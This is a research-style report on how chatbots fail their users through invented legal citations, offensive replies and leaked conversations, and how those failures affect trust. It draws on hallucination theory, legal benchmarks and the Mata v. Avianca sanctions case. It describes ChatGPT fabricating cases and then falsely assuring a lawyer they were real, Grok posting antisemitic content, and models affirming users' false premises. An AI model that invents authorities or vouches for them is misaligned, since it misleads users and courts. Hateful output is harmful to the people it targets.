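# Invented law, offensive replies and leaked data: how chatbots fail their users and what this does to trust

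## What a visible chatbot failure is, and what trust means

A chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. Most current chatbots run on a large language model, which has learned from large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. People use chatbots for legal research, health questions, customer service and company. Chatbots fail in many ways, but three kinds of failure have become public often enough to affect what people think of chatbots: invented law, offensive replies and leaked conversations.

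In March 2023 a New York lawyer opposed an airline's motion to dismiss by citing court decisions that OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, had made up. The airline's counsel could not find the cases, and Judge P. Kevin Castel penalised two lawyers and their firm in his *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023).

In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed an update that had been live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

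By February 2026 a security researcher had found that Chat & Ask AI, a phone app whose makers claim more than 50 million users, left private messages open to outsiders. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* reports that the app exposed hundreds of millions of messages, some about suicide.

These failures are visible in the sense that an ordinary user can see them, or hear about them later, without access to the software. A chatbot that gave one group of people slightly worse advice across a million conversations would also be failing, perhaps more seriously, but no single user could tell.

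### The parts of a deployed chatbot

A chatbot consists of several pieces of software, often from more than one company. When a user sends a message, the application (the website or phone app) passes it to the language model, preceded by the operator's instructions, which are called the system prompt. Many systems also search a collection of documents and give the results to the model to write its answer from, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. An output filter may check the reply and block it. The application then displays the reply and stores the conversation. Some products also post the reply publicly or let the user share the conversation.

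Each part can cause a failure or let one through:

| Part | Invented law | Offensive reply | Leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Writes a plausible citation to a case that does not exist | Continues abuse of a kind found in its training text | Reproduces personal data memorised from its training text |
| System prompt | Pushes the model to answer when it should decline | Invites provocation | Contains confidential text that a user can coax out |
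| Retrieved documents | Supply the wrong or an outdated authority | Supply hostile posts for the model to imitate | Include files the user has no right to see |
| Output filter | Does not check whether the case exists | Misses the abuse | Misses the personal data |
| Application | Shows the answer without a warning | Posts the reply automatically | Stores or shares conversations carelessly |

Invented law comes mostly from the model. Retrieval helps, but the model can still misreport a document it is given. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) points out that legal research tools with retrieval still hallucinate, meaning that they produce plausible text that is false or unsupported.

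Some leaks do not involve the model. Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026) describes Chat & Ask AI as a "wrapper", meaning that it passes messages to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The vulnerability was in the app's own database, but a user who had picked one of those models inside the app might well blame the model's developer.

Offensive replies are the hardest failures to trace to a cause from outside. According to JNS's *xAI apologizes after Grok posts antisemitic violent content*, xAI blamed Grok's posts on lines in its instructions, not on the underlying model. Before that statement, the computer scientist Talia Ringer had guessed that a real fix would probably mean retraining the model, and she called filters and prompt changes "Band-Aids" (Value the Markets, *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*).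 The two views conflict less than they seem to, because instructions can only bring out a tendency the model already has.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust and reliance often move together, but measuring one does not measure the other. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) reviews research on pilots, plant operators and other people who work with machines. It treats trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. It treats reliance as behaviour. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) places trust slightly closer to action, defining it as a willingness to be vulnerable to what another party does, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. Applied to a chatbot, both definitions describe roughly the same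 thing, a user's willingness to depend on the system when it might fail. Researchers usually measure this willingness by questionnaire. To measure reliance, they have to look at what users do, such as whether they follow an answer without checking it.

Lee and See treat trust as an attitude that comes from beliefs about a system and shapes the intention to rely on it. People act on that intention only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller but leave it off because there is no time to engage it.

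People also cooperate with parties they do not trust when they have no alternative, as Mayer and colleagues note. Hicks (2026) writes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that self-represented litigants, people who argue a case without a lawyer, often use AI tools because they cannot get a lawyer. Such a person may rely heavily on a chatbot but trust it very little. A lawyer may trust the same chatbot completely and still check every citation, because court rules hold lawyers responsible for what they file.

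Users can trust a system too much or too little. Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities and can lead to misuse. For example, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Trust that falls short of the system's capabilities can lead to disuse, as when operators in paper mills rejected automatic controllers that would have helped them. Lee and See call this shortfall "distrust", while writers on chatbots tend to prefer "undertrust". On this account, a fall in trust after a failure may be an improvement, depending on how much the user trusted the chatbot before and how reliable the chatbot is for the task.

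Chatbots do some things far better than others, so it matters whether users' trust distinguishes between their functions. Lee and See call this "functional specificity". A user with high functional specificity might let a chatbot reword an email but not supply a legal precedent. Functional specificity is easy to confuse with caution about stakes. One participant in a survey by Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, reported trusting ChatGPT fully when a mistake would not matter and 70–80% when the answer had to be right. That is sensible, but it isn't quite calibration in Lee and See's sense, since a chatbot does not become less accurate because the user has more to lose.

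### Ability, benevolence and integrity

People trust for different reasons, and a failure may destroy one reason and leave the others standing. Mayer and colleagues divide trustworthiness into three beliefs about the trusted party:

- Ability is the set of skills that lets the party perform in some particular domain. A brilliant analyst may be the wrong person to send to an important client.
- Benevolence is the extent to which the party wants to do the truster good, apart from any profit in it.
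- Integrity is adherence to principles that the truster finds acceptable. Consistency, fairness and discretion all count towards it.

The three can vary independently. In Mayer and colleagues' example, an employee looks for a mentor. One manager may know the company thoroughly and deal honestly with everyone, yet have no attachment to this employee, who would then hesitate to admit a mistake. Another may be kind but not know what to tell whom, and could do real damage.

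This suggests the hypothesis that invented law should mainly damage users' belief in a chatbot's ability, because the chatbot has got the law wrong. Offensive replies and leaks should mainly damage belief in benevolence or integrity, because abuse looks like ill will or bad principles and a leak is a breach of discretion. If so, the damage should also spread differently. Ability is specific to a domain, so a user who catches a false citation might stop asking about law but still ask for recipes. A user who doubts the company's integrity has a reason to stop using the chatbot altogether.

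The hypothesis could fail in at least two ways. One is that users may sort failures differently from theorists. They may think a chatbot that cites a non-existent case with complete confidence is lying, which is a matter of integrity, and attribute a badly configured database to incompetence.

The other difficulty is that Mayer and colleagues wrote about people in organisations and restricted their definition to a party whom the truster perceives as acting with volition. Users may differ on whether a chatbot fits that description. For machines, Lee and See translate ability as performance (what the system does), integrity as process (how it works), and benevolence as purpose (why its designers built it). Under that translation, a good part of the blame for a leak or a hateful post should fall on the company, and a questionnaire only about "the chatbot" could miss it.

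### Three ways of meeting a failure

A user may notice a failure, suffer one without noticing, or read about one that happened to someone else. These are psychologically different events, and evidence about one does not apply to the others.

A survey by Ryser and colleagues gives a rough idea of how many users have noticed a chatbot failure. They surveyed 192 people around the turn of 2025, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland. Of the 187 who used language models, 68% said they had encountered a hallucination, 18% said they had not, and 14% were unsure. The researchers recruited through their university, LinkedIn and email, so the percentages are weak evidence about the general public. The 18% also includes both people who never received a false answer and people who believed one.

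A failure that users don't notice gives them no reason to trust the chatbot less, and may even raise their trust because the answer looked fine. Steven Schwartz, who did the research in the 2023 airline case, looked for one of the decisions and could not find it, but "just never thought it could be made up", as he told Castel. Users may discover such a failure much later. One of Ryser and colleagues' participants saw an example of a hallucination in the survey and began to doubt every answer that AI had ever given.

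Data leaks are an unusual kind of visible failure because the app's users see nothing wrong on the screen. Even the victims usually learn of a leak from a notice or a news story.

Reading about a failure may affect trust, since Lee and See count reputation and gossip among its sources. They say the effect depends partly on whether people can connect someone else's situation to their own, which seems likely to hold for chatbots too. A lawyer who reads about a sanctioned lawyer can probably make that connection, but someone who uses a chatbot to plan holidays may not.

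### Why incident counts are not failure rates

Calibrated trust needs a rate, some idea of how often the chatbot fails at a given task. What the public mostly gets is a count. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, puts the trouble in terms of a fraction. The numerator is the number of observed harms, the denominator is the number of opportunities for harm, and for most uses of AI nobody knows the denominator. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, separate three things that a raw count mixes together, which one can write as a product:

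recorded incidents = uses × failures per use × share of failures that someone detects and reports

Suppose a chatbot's use doubles in a year, its failure rate falls by a quarter, and people become twice as likely to report a failure. The number of reported failures then triples (2 × 0.75 × 2 = 3), although the chatbot has become more reliable.

Mengesha and colleagues studied how often chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in conversations where US users sought support. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built from news reports, rose from two in 2024 to 12 in 2025. The researchers' estimate of the number of bad conversations also rose, from about 2.4 million to 4 million. But conversations on the subject tripled, from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went wrong fell from roughly 60% to a third. The estimate is shaky because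 it applies OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every other chatbot, and the researchers' model gave only 59% of the weight to the conclusion that use was growing while harm per use fell. Still, someone who looked only at the database would have seen a sixfold rise in incidents and no sign of improvement.

The legal counts have the same problem. Damien Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists court decisions worldwide that deal with AI-fabricated material. It held 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). It held 1,455 by mid-May 2026, and Hicks puts the figure at more than 2,000 in November. This nearly threefold rise in eleven months is almost no evidence of whether chatbots invent cases more or less often than before, because nobody knows how many filings people wrote with a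 chatbot's help. Judges and opposing lawyers have probably also become quicker to check.

Even the numerator is uncertain. UNC Law Library found that at the start of June 2026 Charlotin had 1,058 American cases, while the legal research services Lexis and Westlaw had flagged 889 and 797. In all three, the library wrote, "we are only seeing the instances when someone got caught", and only those that a court then wrote about. The lists omit false citations that nobody noticed and those that a lawyer spotted and deleted before filing.

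Lists can also include too many cases. The British barrister Matthew Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, openly counts suspected cases as well as confirmed ones. A less careful example appears in Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026), where a commercial tracker listed a Nebraska appeal as an AI incident although the lawyer denied using AI for the passage and the court never established where the two fictitious citations came from.

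Comparing the three kinds of failure by their counts is riskier still, because some are more likely to be noticed and recorded than others. When invented law reaches a court, the opposing side has a motive to check it, and the judge may put the result in writing. Thousands of people see an offensive reply on a public network, but only one sees it in a private chat, and a leak may stay unknown until a researcher happens to look. Databases built from news reports are also biased towards large English-speaking companies, as *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) acknowledges of its own data, and towards sudden, dramatic events. They also merge all reports of one event into a single entry, so the exposure of several hundred million messages can count the same as one bad brief.

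Controlled tests avoid part of this problem. Researchers who ask a chatbot a fixed set of questions know how many chances it had to fail, and they can check every answer, including the ones that would have fooled a user. But they cannot be sure that their questions resemble the ones people really ask.

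## Why chatbots invent legal authorities, and how often

### How a model writes a citation

An American case citation contains several facts in a fixed format. In "Strickland v. Washington, 466 U.S. 668 (1984)", the names are the parties, and "U.S." stands for the *United States Reports*, the volumes that print the Supreme Court's decisions. The decision starts on page 668 of volume 466 and dates from 1984. A citation to a lower court's decision also includes the court's name, and lawyers often add a second page number, a "pincite", for the exact passage they rely on.

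A language model writes a case citation from left to right, a word or part of a word at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next piece, given the text so far, and takes a likely one. A volume number follows the party names, and an abbreviation follows the volume number. This pattern is so common in the training text that models rarely get the format wrong. But the link between a particular pair of names and a page number appears only where somebody cited that case, which may be thousands of places for a landmark case and few or none for a routine ruling. When the training text held little about a case, the model's probabilities spread over many numbers that would all look right. The model will usually write one of them anyway, and no step in this process looks up the case.

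Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, saw this gap-filling when they asked four models who had written particular Supreme Court opinions. The models supplied names, but they named a few justices far too often. Meta's Llama 2 favoured Justice Story, and Google's PaLM 2 favoured Justice McLean.

The parts of a false citation can each be real. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, give the example of "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348". There is a decision on that page of the *Federal Reporter*, which prints the decisions of federal appeals courts, but it is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

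### Four kinds of error

Inventing a case is the most notorious error and the easiest to prove. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) calls it the simplest failure and points out that a real citation may not support the claim beside it. The examples below come from court filings that Liu and colleagues collected and from *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), in which Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested legal research software.

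| Error | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | A self-represented plaintiff in Nevada cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which does not exist | Look up the citation |
| False quotation from a real case | A plaintiff in Colorado quoted a sentence from *Chambers v. NASCO* that is not in the decision | Search the text of the decision |
| Real case misdescribed | Westlaw's AI tool reported the opposite of what the Supreme Court held in *Robers v. United States* | Read and understand the decision |
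| Overturned case cited as good law | Lexis+ AI relied on a California case, *Arturo D.*, and cited as support the decision that overturned it | Check what later courts did |

Anyone with a good database can expose an invented case in a minute, but catching a misdescribed one takes much longer because the citation is genuine and the reader has to work through the decision. For this reason, Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than fabrication. These errors are also common. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, reports that a public tracker of AI hallucinations in court listed 2,203 matters, and that 933 of them involved a real authority cited for a point it does not support. The true share is probably higher, since judges and opponents are most likely to miss this kind of error.

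Chatbots rely on overturned cases for a partly different reason. Lawyers who wrote about a case before it was overturned treated it as good law, and there may be far more of this older text than of anything newer. A model can therefore reproduce its training data faithfully and still be wrong.

### Why training leads to false statements

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a general explanation in two parts. The first is a mathematical argument about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. It shows that a model that cannot tell valid statements from false ones must also write false ones, even if its training text contains no mistakes.

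Call the set of valid statements V and the set of plausible false ones E. Now imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half are false statements picked at random from E. The model takes the test in a mechanical way: it marks a statement as valid if its probability of writing that statement is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false statements. Let m be the share of test items that it marks wrongly, and err the probability that the model, when it writes freely, produces something false. Then

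err ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the share of the training text that lies above the threshold and the share of the model's output that does. Kalai and colleagues show that ordinary pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large gap could improve its training score just by rescaling its probabilities.

To derive the bound, suppose the model wrongly accepts a share *a* of the false statements and wrongly rejects a share *r* of the valid ones. Each half of the test counts equally, so a + r = 2m. Every false statement the model accepts has a probability above 1/|E|, so these statements make up at least *a* of its output. If the model is calibrated, about *r* of its output falls below that threshold. Very little of this part can be valid, because there are only |V| valid statements and each one below the threshold has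 a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must be false. Adding the two false parts gives the bound.

For case citations, the middle term should be tiny because each case has one correct volume and page and a huge number of wrong ones. The error rate is then at least about twice the test failure rate, so a model that misjudged 5% of the test items would get at least roughly 10% of its citations wrong when writing freely.

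How badly a model does on the test depends on the kind of fact. Spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn it from examples. A birthday follows no pattern, and neither does the page on which a decision happens to start. For arbitrary facts of this sort, Kalai and colleagues prove a second bound. Let s be the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the number N of training examples. With a probability of at least 99%,

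err ≥ s − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any of the questions has. The third term makes the bound useless for small datasets. It comes to about 0.12 for a million examples and 0.005 for a billion. With enough data the corrections nearly vanish, so if 20% of birthday facts appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

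When many facts appear only once in a model's training data, this suggests that the data missed many more, and the model can only guess at those. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen exactly once to estimate the chance that the next thing will be new. For example, a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once can expect to find more that are not yet on the list.

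Kalai and colleagues did not test citations, but the legal evidence fits their explanation. Dahl and colleagues found that models made the fewest errors about Supreme Court decisions, more about appeals court decisions and the most about trial court decisions. Among Supreme Court decisions, the error rates of three of the four models fell sharply only for roughly the most prominent tenth.

### Why grading rewards guessing

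After pretraining, developers tune the model further, partly to make it more accurate. They could teach it to say "I don't know" at this stage, but according to the second part of Kalai and colleagues' explanation, the tests developers use to compare models discourage this. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so a model tuned to score well should always guess. Of ten popular tests the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and one gave partial credit.

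They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and taking away t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with a probability p of being right can then expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is above zero exactly when p is above t. At a threshold of 0.9 a wrong answer costs nine points, so a model that is 80% sure would lose a point on average by answering and should abstain. A lawyer who has to sign the brief would presumably want a threshold at least that high.

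### Objections to this account

Kalai and colleagues reject the conclusion, which some writers draw from arguments of this kind, that hallucination is inevitable. Dahl and colleagues, for example, cited an earlier paper by Kalai and Santosh Vempala for the claim that such models must hallucinate at least some of the time. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program never hallucinates if it answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise replies "I don't know". Their bound applies to calibrated models fresh from pretraining, so it explains where false citations come from but doesn't show that a finished product must produce them.

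Another objection concerns truth. *Innovation* (2026) notes that in the earlier framework of Kalai and Vempala a "fact" is simply anything that belongs to the body of documents in question. A model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it wrote something absent from Wikipedia, true or not. The 2025 version is more flexible, since it allows the errors to be actual falsehoods, but the proof still assumes that the training text is free of them. Law does not fit this assumption well. Thousands of documents correctly described the abortion standard in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* as current law until the Supreme Court overturned it in 2022, and those documents are now wrong. The theory therefore covers invented cases well and overturned ones hardly at all. (The researchers do say that mistakes in the training text should push error rates higher.)

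The argument about grading has weaker support than the argument about pretraining. The researchers showed what a model would do if it maximised its score, and they counted tests, but they did not train models under two grading schemes and compare them. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) cites some indirect evidence for the argument, a study by Kirichenko and colleagues in which training models to reason better made them 24% worse on average at abstaining. One would expect this if rewarding right answers also rewards guesses.

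However, better incentives would not give models knowledge they lack. In *LegalCiteBench*, Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) told models to abstain when unsure. The models then made up citations with confidence somewhat less often, but they did not give correct citations any more often.

### The first measurements

Dahl and colleagues produced the first systematic figures on legal hallucination. They drew 5,000 decisions from each of the three levels of the US federal courts and put more than 800,000 questions to four models, across 14 tasks. In the easy tasks, the models had to say whether a case exists or which court decided it. In the hardest, they had to state its central holding, the rule that later courts must follow. For nine tasks the researchers could check the answers against existing databases. For the other five they asked each question twice and had GPT-4 look for contradictions, which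 show that at least one answer is wrong. This method misses any mistake that a model repeats, so it gives only a minimum error rate.

On the tasks with an answer key, GPT-4 was wrong 58% of the time and Llama 2 was wrong 88% of the time. The models did about as well as random guessing when asked whether two decisions agreed. They did best when asked whether a case exists, partly because they tended to answer yes for any case, real or fake.

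The 58% figure comes from a test in which models answered from memory about randomly sampled decisions, most of them obscure. People still mistakenly quote it as the rate at which chatbots get the law wrong. Even then, someone asking about a well-known case would have got more reliable answers, and the models tested are now long out of date.

The models also tended to go along with a user's mistakes. Dahl and colleagues asked them about dissenting opinions by judges who had not dissented, and about the year the Supreme Court overruled cases it had never overruled. The models often supplied the details. Llama 2 rarely did, but it often wrongly denied that the case or the judge existed. This may matter most to people without a lawyer, who are more likely to start from a wrong idea of the law and less likely to notice when an answer repeats it.

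### Why legal research tools still fail

Retrieval-augmented generation should help a great deal, because the model can work from the text of actual decisions. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" linked citations for its product, Lexis+ AI. In spring 2024, Magesh and colleagues tested Lexis+ AI and two products from LexisNexis's rival Thomson Reuters, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. They wrote 202 questions, ranging from bar exam problems to points on which appeals courts disagree, and registered them publicly before the test so that nobody could accuse them of cherry-picking. They graded every answer by hand and counted it as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it.

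Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated in about 17% of answers, and Westlaw's tool in 33%. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and Westlaw's tool 42%. The low figure for Ask Practical Law AI is misleading because the tool gave incomplete answers, including refusals, to 62% of the questions. Nearly half of its complete answers contained a hallucination.

Almost none of this was the invention of cases. LexisNexis could say that its citations were free of hallucination because its links did lead to real documents, whatever those documents said. Magesh and colleagues traced the errors to several causes, which often overlapped:

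- The search found the wrong material. Asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated idea with a similar name. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of its hallucinations.
- The source did not apply. It came from the wrong jurisdiction or concerned the wrong statute, or a later court had overruled it. Search software that matches wording cannot easily tell, because an overruled decision reads just like a valid one.
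- The model misread a suitable source. This contributed to 61% of the hallucinations in Westlaw's tool. In one answer the tool presented a company's own promise to its users as the ruling of the court.

Westlaw's tool also stated rules from overruled decisions without citing those decisions. The researchers suspect that the software wrote the answer first and then removed any citation that Westlaw's database had flagged as bad law. If so, this safeguard against overruled cases removed the citations readers would need to recognize that an answer relied on one.

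The tools were much better than the older chatbots at rejecting false premises. They also hallucinated less than GPT-4 working from memory, but the researchers had told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which probably made it look worse. The questions were deliberately hard, and Magesh and colleagues say their rates are not estimates of how often lawyers meet errors in everyday use. LexisNexis has since released a new version of its tool.

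A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) complained that the Westlaw and Lexis AI tools produce reasonable-sounding text but often cite cases that don't support it.

### Rates in 2026

The study by Liu and colleagues comes closest to measuring how often chatbots give users false legal citations today. They gave the same 92 requests for legal documents to eight ChatGPT models, each of which had at some point been the default for free users. The requests were modelled on real filings in which courts had found false citations. They checked more than 8,000 citations in Westlaw and in CourtListener, a free database of court decisions. About 25% of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were false, compared with 1.23% from the best version of GPT-4o, from mid-2024. The rate rose again to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025.

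These rates are minimums, because Liu and colleagues counted a citation as false only if it led nowhere or to a case with a different name. They did not count false quotations or misdescribed cases. It is unclear why the rate rose again. The newer models cite less famous cases than GPT-3.5 did, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the GPT-4o models cited the most obscure cases.

Even a low rate per citation adds up over a document. Suppose that 2% of a model's citations are false and that the errors are independent of each other. The chance that a brief with 20 citations contains at least one false one is

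1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33

or one in three. With 40 citations it is 55%, and newer models do put more citations into each document. At GPT-5.1's measured rate, a brief with 20 citations would have a 74% chance of containing a false one. In practice errors probably cluster, because a brief on an obscure point gives the model more chances to go wrong. Fewer briefs would then be affected than these figures suggest, but the bad ones would contain several false citations each.

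Demir tested newer models in October 2026, among them Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. For each question, the model read a passage from a court opinion that cites a case, with the description of that case's holding removed, and had to choose the missing holding from a list. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, so the correct answer was "none of these". The six chatbot-style models still chose a holding in 38% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) to 86% (GPT-4o-mini, a much older model) of these questions.

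These percentages don't measure how often chatbots misdescribe cases in ordinary use, because Demir mostly tested small, cheap models on their lowest reasoning settings and built the questions so that a wrong holding would look tempting. They do show that current models still tend to pick an answer when none fits, as Kalai and colleagues would predict. A model called Jev, which returns a probability for each option instead of writing text, chose a wrong holding in only 30% of the altered questions. But its caution also led it to answer "none of these" in 26% of the questions that listed the right holding, while every chatbot-style model did so in fewer than 8%.

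Chen and colleagues asked 21 models, without access to search, for the authorities that a court had cited in a real opinion. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored below 7 out of 100. In more than 94% of their low-scoring answers, 20 of the 21 models named a specific case instead of abstaining. Chen and colleagues call this the "misleading answer rate", but it includes some real cases that the court had not cited.

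None of these three studies measured how often the strongest models of late 2026 invent citations, and those models may well do better. Recent rates for the commercial legal tools are even harder to find, and Demir still quotes the 2024 figure of 17–33%. According to *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026), most reported fabrications come from consumer chatbots rather than legal research platforms. That fits the idea that retrieval prevents invented cases in particular, though it may also reflect who uses which product. The underlying problem, which *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes, is that researchers evaluate legal AI slowly while the products change quickly, and each study measures a different task.

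The published rates may also understate the problem for people without lawyers. Lou and Shin point out that legal tests use questions that experts have tidied up, putting the relevant facts in order and removing the irrelevant ones. Real litigants bury important facts or leave them out. When Lou and Shin degraded a sample of law exam questions in similar ways, all three models they tested did worse.

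### What citation checking catches and misses

The simplest automatic check looks up each citation in a database. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) finds that this catches fabrications with few false alarms if the database is complete enough, but misses many other errors. A tool may pass the check and still misdescribe every case it cites, so the share of citations that fail should not be reported as a hallucination rate.

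A more ambitious checker uses a language model to look up the cases and read them. Liu and colleagues tested such checkers on 1,300 short legal texts. Most were excerpts from real briefs filed before 2022, and the researchers had planted errors in half of these excerpts. GPT-5 found 58% of the errors when it worked from memory and 84% when it could search, but about six in ten of the passages it flagged were fine. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, found only 63% of the errors, but about three-quarters of its flags were right. Errors are much rarer in ordinary briefs than in this test, so false alarms would make up a larger share of the flags in practice.

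Success depended heavily on the type of error. All but the weakest of the searching models found more than 80% of the non-existent cases and mismatched names. GPT-5 also found 95% of the altered quotations and 83% of the misdescribed holdings, while weaker models found only about half of these. No model reliably caught wrong page numbers, and GPT-5 found just 53%. The test did not include overturned cases. CourtListener, the database the checkers searched, does not record whether a decision is still good law.

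Many of the remaining failures come from missing data. Free databases lack some decisions, and the official page numbers of many others are available only through Westlaw or LexisNexis. A weak checker treats a citation's absence from the database as proof that it was fabricated. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of the genuine citations that CourtListener did not contain, and GPT-5 flagged 25%.

A second model can also help. When Demir accepted a chatbot's answer only if a model of Jev's type agreed with it, the number of wrong citations fell by half. A person had to review the answers that were not accepted.

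Self-represented litigants in the United States are the least able to check the cases a chatbot cites, because they seldom have access to commercial legal databases. In Canada, the free public database CanLII covers judgments from all courts and is nearly complete from 2001 onward, so anyone there can at least find out whether a recent case exists.

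## Fabricated law in courts and in customer-facing chatbots

### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that Mata had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyers wanted to reply that Avianca's bankruptcy had paused this deadline, and needed cases to support the argument. *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* (Castel, 2023) describes how the lawyers got these cases.

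Steven Schwartz did the research. He wasn't admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the papers. Their firm's research service had limited access to federal cases, and Schwartz turned to ChatGPT, which he took for a kind of super search engine. He first told it to argue that bankruptcy pauses the deadline. It did so but cited no cases. Schwartz then asked for case law, for specific holdings and for more cases, and ChatGPT made them up.

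LoDuca read the finished brief for style but did not look up any of the cases. Two weeks after he filed it, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases. Judge Castel could not find several of them either, and in April he ordered LoDuca to produce copies.

The lawyers responded with excerpts from eight decisions, six of which ChatGPT had invented. One of the invented decisions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, names three real appeals judges as the panel that decided it. It begins as a claim over the death of George Varghese and turns into a complaint by Anish Varghese, who missed a flight because the airline had overbooked it. It also cites other decisions that do not exist. Another invented decision, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cites itself as a precedent.

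Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case and whether the others were fake. ChatGPT replied that they were real and that he could find them on Westlaw and LexisNexis. The screenshots have no dates, so it is less clear when he asked. In May he told the court that ChatGPT had assured him its content was reliable, which suggested that he had asked before filing and had been deceived. In June he said that he had asked only after Castel threatened sanctions, when he already suspected that the cases were fake and was testing ChatGPT. Castel treated the change of story as evidence of bad faith.

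In June 2023 Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty jointly on the two lawyers and their firm. He also made them write to Mata and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He saw nothing wrong with using a reliable AI tool, but he faulted the lawyers for not checking their filing and then standing by it. He wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had owned up in March or April. On the same day he dismissed Mata's claim because it had been filed too late.

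The programmer Simon Willison (2025) recalls assuming that the story would spread widely and keep lawyers from making the same mistake.

### How many cases, and whose

Damien Charlotin's database is the usual source for the number of such cases. It includes a decision if the court discusses the use of AI more than in passing and finds or implies that a party relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is not enough, although Charlotin makes some exceptions, which he describes as a judgement call. The database covers false quotations and other AI-generated arguments as well as invented cases.

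The database held about 160 cases at the start of July 2025. The legal data company Vaquill (2026) found 2,184 cases in it on 12 October 2026, of which 1,492 were American. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports 2,334 cases by 23 November.

Sources disagree on whether the problem is still growing. In February 2026 a federal appeals court wrote that it was getting worse. Charlotin told Robert that there are not that many cases, all things considered. His figures for 2026 fall from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the decline mainly to better AI models.

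The real fall may be smaller, because decisions often reach the database late. The four figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years. But the database held only 712 cases at the end of December 2025, so Charlotin must have added roughly 230 of those 944 later, an increase of about a third. If the count for the third quarter of 2026 also grew by a third, it would reach about 500 and exceed the first quarter's. The counts for the earlier quarters will probably grow too, but by less, since Charlotin has had longer to find their cases.

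Others keep national counts. In Canada, Macintosh Zheng (*Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts*, 2026) searched published decisions for the phrases judges use when they cannot find an authority. Matthew Lee's British tracker, which includes suspected cases, reached 100 entries in October 2026.

| Country | Count | Self-represented | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (Vaquill, from Charlotin's data, October 2026) | 1,492 | 59% | 39% |
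| Canada (Macintosh Zheng, January 2024 to March 2026) | 111 | 78% | not given |
| United Kingdom (Lee, October 2026) | 100 | 64% | 18% |

People without lawyers are the largest group in all three countries. These figures are counts, not rates, so they do not show that people without lawyers are more careless than lawyers. Vaquill's count of entries involving American lawyers has also risen quickly, from four for 2023 to 14 for 2024, 207 for 2025 and 361 for 2026 up to October.

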